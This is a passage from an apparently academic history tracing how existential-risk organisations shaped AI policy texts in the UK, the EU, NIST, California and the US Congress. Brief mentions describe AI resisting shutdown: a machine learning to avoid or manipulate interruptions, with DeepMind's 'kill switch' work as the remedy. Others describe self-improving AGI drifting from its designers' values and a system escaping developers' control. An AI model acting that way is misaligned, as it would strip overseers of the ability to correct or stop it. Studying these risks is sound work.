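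The committee borrowed its working definition of AI openly and at length from *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), a submission from the futurist organisation Transpolitica. The definition covers software "that specializes in a single area or task". It suited an inquiry about existing technology, and it left general AI outside the subject from the fourth paragraph onwards.

### The missing words and the Hawking quotation

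The word "extinction" does not appear in the report. "Existential" appears only in CSER's name, and "superintelligent" only in the title of an article cited in a footnote. The committee opened with Turing's hope that machines would one day compete with people in all intellectual fields, but left out his expectation that they would take control, which Price had supplied. It also left out the survey dates Cotton-Barratt had given at the hearing, noting only that people disagreed about whether general AI was possible and when it might arrive.

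The committee also left out the sceptics' views on superintelligence. It quoted AAAI and UKCRC on the need to test machines before using them, but it did not repeat Jennings's assurance about the lifetimes of those in the room. The MPs had often raised superintelligence at the hearing but hardly discussed it in their report, whereas the White House had discussed it for a page and mostly sided with the sceptics.

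Two passages nevertheless count as existential-risk language. The stronger is in the introduction, at the end of a paragraph on machine translation. It quotes "Professor Stephen Hawking and others", who wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "and potentially our worst mistake ever". The quotation comes from a 2014 *Huffington Post* article by Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The next paragraph discusses the difference between robots and AI, and none of the recommendations refers to the warning.

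The committee already had the same argument in evidence. Price had urged it not to put the issue off because it seemed "too much like science fiction". The drafters chose the version that carried a famous physicist's name. They had known about it for months, since Blackwood had put the article's central claim to Moyes at the hearing. This is good evidence that the report's most alarming sentence came from the press rather than from a submission.

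But the press drew partly on the same network. Tegmark had co-founded FLI, and Musk, whom Blackwood quoted, had largely paid for FLI's first research grants. The network helped put the warning in newspapers and on websites, where MPs found it. As with Bostrom's book, the groups may have influenced officials more through what they told the public than through what they sent to the committee.

The other passage describes a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics. It would let people interrupt a machine repeatedly without the machine learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. Bostrom recommended this kind of interruptibility to the White House in July 2016. Stuart Armstrong of FHI was one of the researchers, but the committee named only DeepMind and the university, citing a BBC news story from June 2016. Three of its members, including Blackwood, may also have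 heard of the work when they visited DeepMind two days before the story appeared, since the company talked to them about safety.

The passage comes under the heading "Safety and Control", the same words OSTP had used for its workshop in Pittsburgh. The committee cited the American workshops. But the heading is too ordinary to prove that the committee borrowed it, and most of the text under it is about checking that software works as intended.

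### The proposal for a commission

The committee's main recommendation on ethics was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The existential-risk groups had proposed a similar body in their joint submission, a "Warnock-style" commission named after the philosopher Mary Warnock, who led an official examination of the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. Future Advocacy, which also gave evidence, made the same proposal. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had published its own version in February 2016, before the inquiry began.

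| Who proposed it | What kind of body | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nesta | A Machine Intelligence Commission, with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution | Build informed public trust and increase the benefits of smart machines |
| Price | A standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser | Monitor the long-term future of AI and advise on it |
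| FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project | A commission modelled on Warnock's | Put British expertise to the best use |
| The committee | A standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science | Examine social, ethical and legal implications, set principles and advise on regulation |

The committee cited the joint submission for the Warnock comparison, so the submission can fairly be credited with some influence. But Jennings had also recommended Warnock's inquiry to the MPs as a model on 24 May, before Cotton-Barratt spoke, because it had been followed by a regulator and had gone better than the debate over genetically modified crops. The committee chose the location because it had already persuaded the government to set up a Council of Data Ethics at the Turing Institute and wanted the two bodies to work closely together.

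At the hearing, Cotton-Barratt was less keen on a new body than the committee later was. When Matt Warman asked him whether AI needed its own ethics council, Cotton-Barratt said the planned data ethics council was probably about right for now, and that the question might need another look in a few years.

FHI went further in its evidence, proposing a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry representatives and ministries, according to the Oxford Martin School (2016), which then housed the institute. The committee quoted a nearly identical list from Cotton-Barratt's written note, where it describes a "community of interest". The committee's own list for the commission also includes social scientists, philosophers and industry, but adds lawyers, campaign groups and members of the public, and leaves out the ministries. Microsoft's Coplin had asked for campaign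 groups and the people who use the technology to take part, and his request may have influenced the additions.

FHI had also proposed regulatory bodies for industry and government. The committee decided that it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector, but it wanted the commission to advise on any regulation needed to set "limits to [AI's] progression". This phrase is the closest the recommendations come to the groups' concerns, but the committee did not explain it, and it could refer as easily to autonomous weapons as to superintelligence.

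Nesta, Jennings and the committee's own earlier work were enough to lead MPs to the idea of a commission without the groups. The groups probably strengthened the case, but their distinctive contribution, Price's insistence on a long-term remit, was not adopted. The commission would have examined "recent and potential developments", a remit that could include superintelligence but did not require anyone to consider it.

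The formal minutes do not help explain the choice. On 13 September, five members approved all 99 paragraphs without a vote. Blackwood had left the chair in July, and neither Stringer nor Dowd attended the meeting.

### What the government did with the recommendation

A select committee's report does not bind ministers. The government may reject a recommendation in its reply, or agree to it and then do nothing or do something different. In a recent example known to the MPs, a minister promised in March 2015 to establish a leadership council for robotics, but when the committee asked what had become of it, the department answered that "things have moved on since then". Ministers had, however, agreed to the data ethics council. An outside group that has persuaded a committee therefore still needs the committee to persuade the government.

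On 21 October 2016 Alan Wilson, the chief executive of the Turing Institute, wrote to the committee's new chair, Stephen Metcalfe. In the letter, quoted by Tech Monitor, he offered to lead the creation of the commission "should this recommendation be taken forward". Metcalfe welcomed the offer, but neither of them could carry out the recommendation without the government.

In a letter of 30 November about a separate study of robotics and AI, 10 Downing Street (2016) summarised the MPs' report as a case for better coordination, a government strategy, and skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The summary did not mention the commission or safety. This is understandable, since the committee had complained most strongly about skills and leadership.

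The UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* dates the government response to 16 January 2017, about five weeks after the usual two-month target. The next day the Royal Society (2017) published comments from the scientists leading its work on data and machine learning. Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired a joint project with the British Academy on data governance, welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" in setting principles and regulation, but did not mention a commission. Peter Donnelly described a parallel project on the potential of machine learning over the next five to ten years.

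The expertise offered was therefore about data and the near future. The government's earlier evidence to the inquiry had the same focus. When asked how it would handle the ethics of AI, the department named the national academies, the Government Office for Science, the Aerospace Technology Institute and the Turing Institute, but not FHI or CSER, which the committee would soon cite as proof of British leadership.

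The MPs kept Price's idea of a permanent watch on AI but dropped the long-term future from its remit. The government then declined to set up the commission at the Turing Institute, though it later created a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which took on some of the same work.

### The Lords Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017 to 2018

The groups had better access to the next inquiry. The House of Lords appointed a temporary Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017, and the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists Bostrom, FHI's director, among the witnesses for questions 1 to 8. He appeared at the start, with the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. In the Commons, FHI had sent a research fellow, who followed a panel of engineers. Bostrom spoke while the Lords members were still forming their first impressions, but they had much more evidence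 to hear. The numbered questions run to at least 189, and the later witnesses include Nvidia, the Turing Institute and several lawyers.

FHI and CSER also sent written evidence. Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, drew on contributions from three CSER colleagues, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. In the first section, Beard discussed the benefits of AI rather than catastrophe, and argued that the committee should care about who receives those benefits as well as how large they are. Beard also mentions a second submission, written mainly by Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre with contributions from CSER staff.

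This makes a search for borrowed wording harder to interpret. CSER, whose stated purpose is to study extinction, chose to open with an argument about fairness. If peers took up that argument, CSER would have influenced them without leaving any existential-risk language in their report. Presumably its staff had also learned what a committee of this kind wants to read.

The committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* on 16 April 2018 and received the government's reply on 28 June, according to the UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In the reply, the government promised measures "aligned with" public concerns about data-driven technology. The surrounding passage is about data protection, clearer rules for businesses and public awareness of AI in everyday life. A search of official texts for the vocabulary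 of alignment would find this phrase, but it is unrelated to the problem that Bostrom and his colleagues study.

### The Lords inquiry into extreme risks, 2021

In 2021 another Lords committee examined how well the country prepares for extreme risks of every kind. Unlike earlier inquiries, this one covered the groups' own subject. The committee first asked what people understood by the term "extreme risk". Avin, Sundaram and colleagues answered for CSER in *Written evidence (RSK0063)* with a classification that included global catastrophic and existential risks. Toby Ord of FHI also gave evidence. Martin Rees, who co-founded CSER with Price and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, was a member of the House of Lords and could speak to its members directly.

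A committee that asks outsiders to define its central term is unusually open to their wording. But because the inquiry was broad, a match between their wording and the report's would be limited evidence about AI. A long discussion of existential risk could be about pandemics or nuclear war.

On 27 September 2021, CSER also responded directly to a call for evidence on a new national resilience strategy from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) used CSER's preferred term, "existential risk", in its title. Four of its eight authors, Matthijs Maas, Tom Hobson, Lalitha Sundaram and Jess Whittlestone, had also written the submission to the Lords.

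The government published its resilience framework in December 2022. By then officials could have met CSER's ideas through its reply to the Cabinet Office or through the Lords inquiry, and CLTR had been making a similar case to them with *Future Proof*. They had also just lived through a pandemic, which gave them reason to consider such risks without a think tank's prompting. A phrase shared by the framework and CSER's evidence to the Lords may therefore have reached officials without passing through Parliament. To separate the two routes, a researcher would need a shared phrase that appears in only one of CSER's submissions, or the Cabinet Office's notes on the replies it received.

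## Successive published drafts: the EU ethics guidelines and the US risk management framework

The White House and the Commons committee published only finished texts, so readers can't tell what the drafters had already written when the submissions arrived. Two other bodies also published dated drafts, so readers can see when a sentence was added or removed and who had asked for the change by then. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft of its ethics guidelines in 2018 and the final text in 2019. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in stages between 2021 and 2023.

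### The European draft of December 2018

The European Commission released the expert group's draft on 18 December 2018, with a notice that the views were the group's own. The first chapter set out rights and principles and ended with five "critical concerns". Four were about technology that existed or seemed close: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth was headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

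The members began that passage by conceding that all existing AI was confined to particular domains and needed skilled people to specify its targets. They then gave three examples of what might come later: artificial consciousness, machines that form moral judgments and act on them, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. They wrote that such scenarios might be very unlikely but could in some cases cause very great harm, so it made sense to spend resources on reducing the uncertainty.

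A footnote explained the danger of self-improving AGI. Even if the original designers had carefully built human values into the first system, nothing would ensure that the more powerful successors it developed kept the same goals. Nate Soares of MIRI had warned the White House about a different problem, that people might specify the goals wrongly at the outset.

The members warned readers that they disagreed about the whole list of concerns. They called the longer-term passage "highly controversial" and asked the public to comment on it specifically.

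### What remained in April 2019

The final text came out on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group kept the passage on longer-term concerns but shortened it, moved it and changed its argument.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | At the end of the chapter on rights and principles | In a later part that gives examples of opportunities and concerns |
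| Status of the concerns | They can be "identified" | They can be "hypothesised" |
| Examples | Three in the main text, each with its own explanatory footnote | Five in a single footnote: AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI |
| How AGI might do harm | It could lose its alignment with human values as it improves itself | No explanation |
| Members' disagreement | A warning above the passage, with a request for comments | A remark in the footnote that many think the examples unrealistic |
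| What to do | Invest resources in reducing uncertainty | Assess the topics regularly |

Between December and April, the group removed the explanation of how a machine might escape its designers' intentions and the proposal to spend money on the problem. A word search would give a misleading picture of these changes, because the final footnote has two terms that the December passage lacked, "super-intelligence" and "transformative AI".

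The objection in the footnote doesn't fully answer the argument it replaced. In December the members had already granted that the scenarios might be very improbable, but argued that the possible harm was large enough to justify some research anyway. Somebody who finds the scenarios unrealistic still has to show that the probability is too small to matter, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. The group published no such argument. It still concluded that the subject deserved attention, but called only for regular assessment.

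The guidelines kept a short paragraph on long-term risks in the main text, but accounts of them tend to overlook it and exaggerate the cut. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the section had "disappeared completely" and that only a hint in a footnote remained. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, complained in an op-ed that the guidelines ignored long-term risks (extracts appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*).

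### Tallinn, Metzinger and the authorship of the passage

Jaan Tallinn was a member of the group. The list at the end of the December draft gives his affiliation as Ambient Sound Investment and names no existential-risk organisations. On the day the final guidelines came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced that its co-founder Tallinn had been one of the 52 experts.

Tallinn belonged to the body that wrote the text, which gave him better access than any existential-risk group had in Washington or Westminster. Bostrom and Cotton-Barratt had only answered parliamentarians' questions. But Tallinn's membership alone doesn't show that he wrote or defended the passage on longer-term concerns, and the published accounts of the dispute don't mention him.

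Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger, who held a chair at Mainz, and other members of the group. They credit the warnings in the draft EU guidelines to "Metzinger and others". The draft is consistent with this. Its first of three examples is artificial consciousness, with a footnote warning that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, a long-standing interest of Metzinger's. The same list of concerns also cites a paper on virtual reality by Metzinger and Michael Madary.

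The footnote on AGI is harder to attribute. By 2018, self-improving machines and "value alignment" were too familiar to identify a particular author. "Goal-permanence", the footnote's term for keeping the same aims through successive redesigns, is more unusual. An earlier text by one of the members that used it in the same sense would be a useful clue. Without such a text, the most likely explanation is that Metzinger drafted the passage with at least one other member, and Tallinn is an obvious candidate.

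At least one outsider, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has written about existential risk, tried to help them. He commented publicly on the draft in January. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) recalled working with Metzinger on text for the guidelines towards the end of the process, but said that none of it reached the final version.

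### Who wanted it out

Klöver and Fanta reported that two other members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. The article does not include a response from either of them, and it relies heavily on members who were unhappy with the outcome. If the report is right, it explains well why the compromise was a paragraph on those concerns with a footnote recording that many disagreed.

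It also complicates the usual account that industry weakened the guidelines. That account is mainly about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would ban outright. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to define some. They held workshops and proposed limits on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, facial recognition and disguised AI systems. According to Metzinger, the company representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had secured its removal. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

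Companies had the most members. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four of them were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta added the trade associations to the companies and counted 26, exactly half. But Dignum and Floridi were academics. On the reported facts, the strongest resistance to the passage on AGI came from the few members who specialised in ethics, and industry may have had little to do with it.

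Comparing published drafts cannot detect changes made before the first one was released. In the dispute over red lines, the main softening of terminology happened before publication. The December draft already listed the uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to prohibit under the heading "critical concerns", and only the members' own accounts reveal the earlier change.

Floridi and Dignum had also supplied much of the guidelines' content. Along with two other members of the group, Raja Chatila and Francesca Rossi, they had helped write a 2018 article for a project called AI4People. The December draft took its five ethical principles from that article and cited it repeatedly. Four survived in some form: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and who is accountable for it.

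The article also gave the existential-risk groups a citation, though one of little significance. AI4People had surveyed six earlier sets of principles, which the draft lists in a footnote. One is the set that FLI organised at Asilomar in 2017, which calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI. AI4People condensed the six sets into four principles borrowed from medical ethics and added explicability. FLI's work therefore reached the expert group with nothing specific to catastrophe left in it.

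### What the public comments could have changed

Metzinger's slides show that the members had little time to use the comments. They planned to agree in principle on the first two chapters at a meeting on 14 February, thirteen days after the consultation closed, and somebody had to process the replies and pick out the main points for discussion before then. The third chapter was due on 25 February, and the members were to finish the document at a meeting on 18 and 19 March. On the second day of that meeting, Metzinger was already listing AGI and artificial consciousness among the "unsolved issues" and calling the guidelines short-sighted.

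The Center for Data Innovation's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a reply to the draft, argued for changes in the direction the group eventually took. It objected to the draft's negative tone, which the think tank thought would slow the adoption of AI and put students off careers in the field. It asked the group to distinguish clearly between speculative and proven concerns, and to separate narrow AI from AGI in its definitions. The change from "identified" to "hypothesised" is the sort of edit this request would produce, but the reply may not have influenced it. The December draft had already called the long-term concerns speculative, and members hostile to the passage did not need a think tank to persuade them.

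CSER also replied. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft*, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield introduced CSER as a group that studies "the security implications of emerging technologies". The word "existential" appears only in the group's name. They did not accept the invitation to comment on longer-term concerns, and wrote nothing about AGI or extinction. They mentioned catastrophe of that kind only when they criticized the "robot apocalypse" narrative and its utopian opposite, which they hoped to replace with something more balanced.

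They offered a list of practical methods, most of them from a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI that they had written with 26 others. The list included mathematical proofs that a system behaves as intended, security features built into AI chips, protection for whistleblowers, and risk assessment before researchers publish dangerous findings. They also suggested that it might sometimes be appropriate to monitor the inputs to AI, such as hardware, talent, code and data, as other regimes monitor nuclear material. Perhaps they left the long-term passage to Tallinn, or judged that officials would find security advice easier to use. Either way, their reply can't have strengthened the passage or helped to weaken it.

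In response to the consultation, they recommended "red teaming", in which security experts attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses, and noted that the draft did not mention it. The final guidelines define the term in their glossary. This is the best candidate for a change that an existential-risk group obtained through the consultation, but the practice was already standard in computer security, and any of several hundred other respondents might have proposed it.

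On the second point, Avin and Belfield advised keeping robustness and safety as separate requirements, as they were in the draft's list of ten, because each had its own research field. Robustness means resistance to errors and attack, while safety means that a system does not hurt people or the environment. The group instead combined them as "technical robustness and safety", one of seven requirements in the final list.

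So the group's members shaped the existential-risk language in the European guidelines far more than the consultation did. Some members put it into the draft, and others seem to have cut it back. Membership let Metzinger, and perhaps Tallinn, propose several paragraphs that no outside reply could have placed there, but 50 other people had the same chance to propose text, and some of them were prepared to leave over the language. The group also could not bind the Commission. After the White Paper on AI of February 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

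### The NIST framework, 2021 to 2023

NIST staff wrote the US framework themselves, with no equivalent of the EU's expert group. Congress had instructed the agency to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST issued a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, a first full draft in March 2022 and a second in August. Outsiders could comment after each and attend open workshops, but they had no vote on the wording. NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

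The final framework contains a stronger instruction than anything in the European guidelines. If a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage those risks. The second draft already contained a very similar sentence, so comments on that draft may have affected the details but could not have supplied the idea.

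The outside text that most resembles it is *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, released in June 2022, between the two drafts. Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, who all had ties to the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it as a resource for NIST. They recommended that organisations look for unintended uses and misuses of their systems, include factors that could lead to catastrophe when assessing risks and impacts, identify harms to human rights, and report what they found. They proposed separate guidance on increasingly general-purpose AI for later versions.

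Barrett and colleagues pass the first two tests of influence, at least for the August draft, because they wrote before it appeared and NIST was inviting contributions. The wording is weaker evidence. "Catastrophic" is an ordinary term in engineering and insurance, where it can describe a dam failure or a chemical leak, and NIST's sentence doesn't mention AGI, loss of control or extinction. NIST's instruction to stop development is more distinctive, but Barrett and colleagues asked organisations to find and report catastrophic risks, and the main recommendations in their summary don't include stopping development.

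FLI also sent comments to NIST during the process, so even if the existential-risk network supplied the idea, it may not have come from the Berkeley paper. NIST could also have thought of it without the network, since stopping work when a hazard becomes intolerable is a familiar rule in industrial safety, and a risk framework without such a rule would have an obvious gap. To credit a particular commenter, a researcher would have to find a request for that instruction in a submission made before August 2022 and check that nobody else had made the same request.

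The two bodies handled the subject differently, perhaps partly because of who had to agree on the text. The European members sought consensus on a passage about conscious machines and self-improving AGI, and some of them thought any mention of these subjects would discredit the document. NIST's staff only had to be convinced that a sentence was sound risk management. Such a sentence could cover the scenarios that worried Barrett and colleagues without requiring anyone at NIST, or any company using the framework, to believe in superintelligence.

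## Text written outside government: resolutions and bills

Legislators sometimes take text from someone else, whereas the European expert group and NIST's staff wrote their own, whatever they had read beforehand. In 2018 both houses of the California Legislature endorsed a list of principles that FLI had published the year before. In Britain, CSER researchers advised a member of the House of Lords on drafting a bill, according to their university. The US Congress put a definition of "existential risk" into federal law in December 2022, but it is much less clear who supplied that wording.

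### California and the Asilomar principles

FLI's conference at Asilomar in January 2017 produced 23 short principles for developing AI. Five concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and the last five "longer-term issues". On 5 April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced ACR 215, a resolution endorsing all of them.

The list of principles in the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) is almost identical to the one in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The differences are an added comma in the principle on personal privacy and small changes to the three headings. The legislators replaced the institute's short introduction with their own preamble, but they kept even the open questions in the principle on research funding, including what "legal and ethical status" AI should have.

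The five long-term principles have exactly the same wording in both texts:

- Capability caution: nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts do not agree on them.
- Importance: advanced AI could be a "profound change in the history of life on Earth", and people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
- Risks: planning and mitigation should match the expected impact of AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks".
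- Recursive self-improvement: systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to very rapid growth need "strict safety and control measures".
- Common good: people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

The principle on risks contains both a warning and an argument based on expected impact, which normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people matters as much as the certain death of eight million. The European expert group used similar reasoning in its December 2018 draft and removed it four months later. California's legislators endorsed the principle without changing a word, though probably few of them noticed the argument.

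Their own preamble is much milder. It mentions image recognition, automated trading and driverless vehicles, and predicts that AI will disrupt healthcare, law and other fields. It says AI will bring great benefits if developers ensure "security, reliability, and consonance with human values". It does not mention catastrophe, and it attributes the principles to the people who met at Asilomar but does not name FLI.

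The preamble also makes the supporters sound more eminent than FLI did. FLI counted 1,200 researchers in AI and robotics and 2,342 other signatories. The preamble describes the researchers as "the world's leading AI researchers" and the others as leaders in government, industry and academia, though the signatories FLI named included the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

FLI therefore certainly wrote the principles, but it is unclear what part it played in getting them to Sacramento. In Nick-Kearney's *Kiley*, an interview for the news service Techwire, the assemblyman complained that the Legislature had considered AI only in a "fairly limited and narrow way". Kiley said he was using the resolution to begin a conversation with researchers, which the principles recommend. He mentioned that Musk, Hawking and the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had endorsed them. In *State of California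 Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), FLI thanked Kiley for "leading the charge". Neither account explains how he came across the principles. FLI may have approached him, or he may have read about them in the news.

Nobody voted against the resolution. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018), a record of its progress, lists 73 sponsors, 52 of them Democrats and 20 Republicans, and a final Senate vote of 39 to 0 on 30 August. This support is weak evidence that legislators worried about superintelligence. They were voting on a package that also favoured privacy, shared prosperity and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, and they gave up nothing by supporting it. Kiley himself said that the endorsement would help to reinforce "California's competitive edge", although the list ends by putting all humanity before any one state.

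The resolution expresses the Legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy, but it has no legal force. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the principles set no enforceable rules, but called the vote "an important and historic show of support".

The endorsement did give legislative staff something to cite. In 2023 another assemblyman introduced a nearly identical resolution, shortly after the heads of several AI companies signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a staff analysis, said that the measure did not "speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement, although the principle on existential risks was on the previous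 page of the analysis.

Two years later, staff made the opposite mistake. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) analysed a bill to stop defendants from blaming harm on an AI system that had acted autonomously. It cited ACR 215 and quoted what it called a "key admonition" of the principles, to recognise that AI's risks "are potentially catastrophic or existential". The principles contain no such sentence, although it is a fair paraphrase. A later document that repeats the misquotation will be easier to trace to its source than one that quotes the principles correctly.

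### Lord Bird's bill in Britain

Outsiders who help write a bill can hope for more than a statement of support, because a bill creates duties if it is enacted. John Bird, a member of the House of Lords and co-founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, promoted a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill to make government consider the long-term effects of its actions.

The fullest account of CSER's part in it is the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study written to show the effects of the centre's research. It begins with a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*. Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student affiliated with CSER, co-wrote the paper, and CSER researchers supervised the work. The paper recommended an all-party parliamentary group for future generations. Such groups are informal associations of MPs and peers and, unlike select committees, cannot require the government to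 respond. CSER researchers set up the group with members of several parties, and the centre hosted its secretariat for the first year.

Bird became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and went to Cambridge on 1 March to discuss his campaign and the bill with CSER. According to the university, the centre's researchers advised on the drafting, and the bill includes some recommendations from the 2018 paper. The university doesn't say which ones, and the only recommendation it describes is the parliamentary group itself, which needed no legislation.

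Bird's bill could instead have drawn on Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act, which has almost the same title and passed in 2015, three years before the paper came out. Only a provision that the Welsh Act lacks would be evidence of CSER's influence.

Bird gave the university a testimonial confirming that without CSER's work his campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist. Because Bird sponsored the bill, this is good evidence that CSER encouraged him, but it doesn't show whether CSER influenced the wording. By contrast, the California text contains FLI's words, but it isn't known whether FLI did anything to get them included.

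Cargill and John (2021), in *The Long View*, a collection of essays on policy for the distant future, claim more modestly that the parliamentary group "supported the creation" of the bill. They also credit the group with pushing Parliament to set up a select committee on risk assessment, evidently the Lords committee on extreme risks. If they are right, people close to CSER helped to bring about the inquiry as well as giving evidence to it. Comparing CSER's evidence with the committee's report would not show that earlier influence.

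Neither account connects the bill with AI. The parliamentary group did hold five events on managing technological risks, with CSER speakers. But Cargill and John present the bill as a way to examine every law for its long-term effects, which would appeal equally to someone concerned about the climate or public debt. Bird's bill had not become law by the end of 2022, so any wording that CSER contributed created no legal duties.

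### The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 June 2022. They were the two most senior members of the Senate's homeland security committee, which adopted a revised version of the bill on 3 August. Congress included a further revision in the annual defence authorisation law, enacted on 23 December.

All three versions are public. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) is the bill as introduced. The Senate's reported text of the same title (2022) shows the committee's revision next to the deleted original. The final provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*.

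| | Introduced in June | Adopted by the committee in August | Enacted in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the risk of human extinction" | The potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction | Same as in August |
| Global catastrophic risk | Risk of events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation globally | Same as in June | Risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation globally |
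| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that can greatly harm or destroy civilisation, or lead to extinction | Same as in June | Threats that may destroy critical infrastructure, make it fail, or greatly harm civilisation |
| Experts whom officials must consult | Specialists in global catastrophic and existential risks, including some from outside government | Same as in June | Specialists in listed hazards, from pandemics to emerging technologies |
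| Who must produce the assessment | The President, with a new interagency committee | Same as in June | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of the federal emergency agency |

The drafters used the researchers' term but kept only the part of Bostrom's definition that covers extinction. Under their definition, permanent rule by machines would count as a global catastrophe at most. An adviser from an existential-risk group might have simplified the definition for Congress, or a Senate aide might have defined the term by the ordinary meaning of its words.

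The later changes mostly weakened the language. After August, one definition lost the word "destroy" and another lost its reference to extinction. This left the definitions slightly incoherent, because an existential risk still means a risk of extinction, while an "existential threat" need only endanger critical infrastructure. The change to the consultation duty matters more in practice. The June wording described almost exactly the people who worked at FHI or CSER. Under the final wording, officials can meet the duty by consulting virologists, volcanologists and other specialists who have never studied extinction.

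The drafts show when these changes were made but not who asked for them. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), Portman and Senator Alex Padilla offered the August revision, which "incorporated agency technical drafting assistance" and clarified the defined terms. Federal agencies therefore helped with the wording. The report mentions no help from an outside group, but it deals mainly with what happened in committee, and senators' staff can accept suggested language from anyone before a bill is introduced.

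Statements by the bill's supporters do not show whether anyone outside government helped draft it. *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, a press release from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, credits nobody outside the Senate. *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, an article by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, called the bill "the first critical step towards a national preparedness plan", but such support is not evidence that the organisation helped draft it.

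None of the three versions names AI in its definitions or in its list of what the assessment must cover. The closest wording is "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", which is broad enough to include a system that accidentally escapes its developers' control. Peters's press release and the committee's report described a different danger, that people might abuse AI in ways that pose a catastrophic risk. Neither explained that an AI system might cause a catastrophe nobody intended.

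The committee cited a 2021 report by the Global Challenges Foundation in support of its remark about AI. The foundation had commissioned two studies of global catastrophic risk from CSER in 2019, which gives the remark a distant link to the network. The committee also cited the National Intelligence Council, a US government body, on how technology can both reduce and create existential risk. Senate staff could therefore have found the term in a government publication rather than through an existential-risk group.

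The Act binds officials but not AI companies. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and then every ten years, with expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of catastrophe over the next 30 years. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates the first assessment to around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline.

### Copying and legal force

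These cases suggest that copying is easiest to prove in texts that impose the fewest obligations. California copied an entire list into a non-binding resolution, while the Act, which created duties, has no known outside author. This may be because officials who will have to carry out a law have more reason to edit it. The US drafts show that agencies contributed and the language became milder.

Whether a text is binding does not explain how easily its wording can be traced. The White House report of 2016, the Commons committee's report and the European guidelines were not binding, yet their wording was hard to trace. California's resolution is easy to trace because its purpose was to endorse a published document, which meant reproducing it. Binding laws can borrow just as openly, as when American states enforce electrical and building codes that private organisations wrote, which many do.

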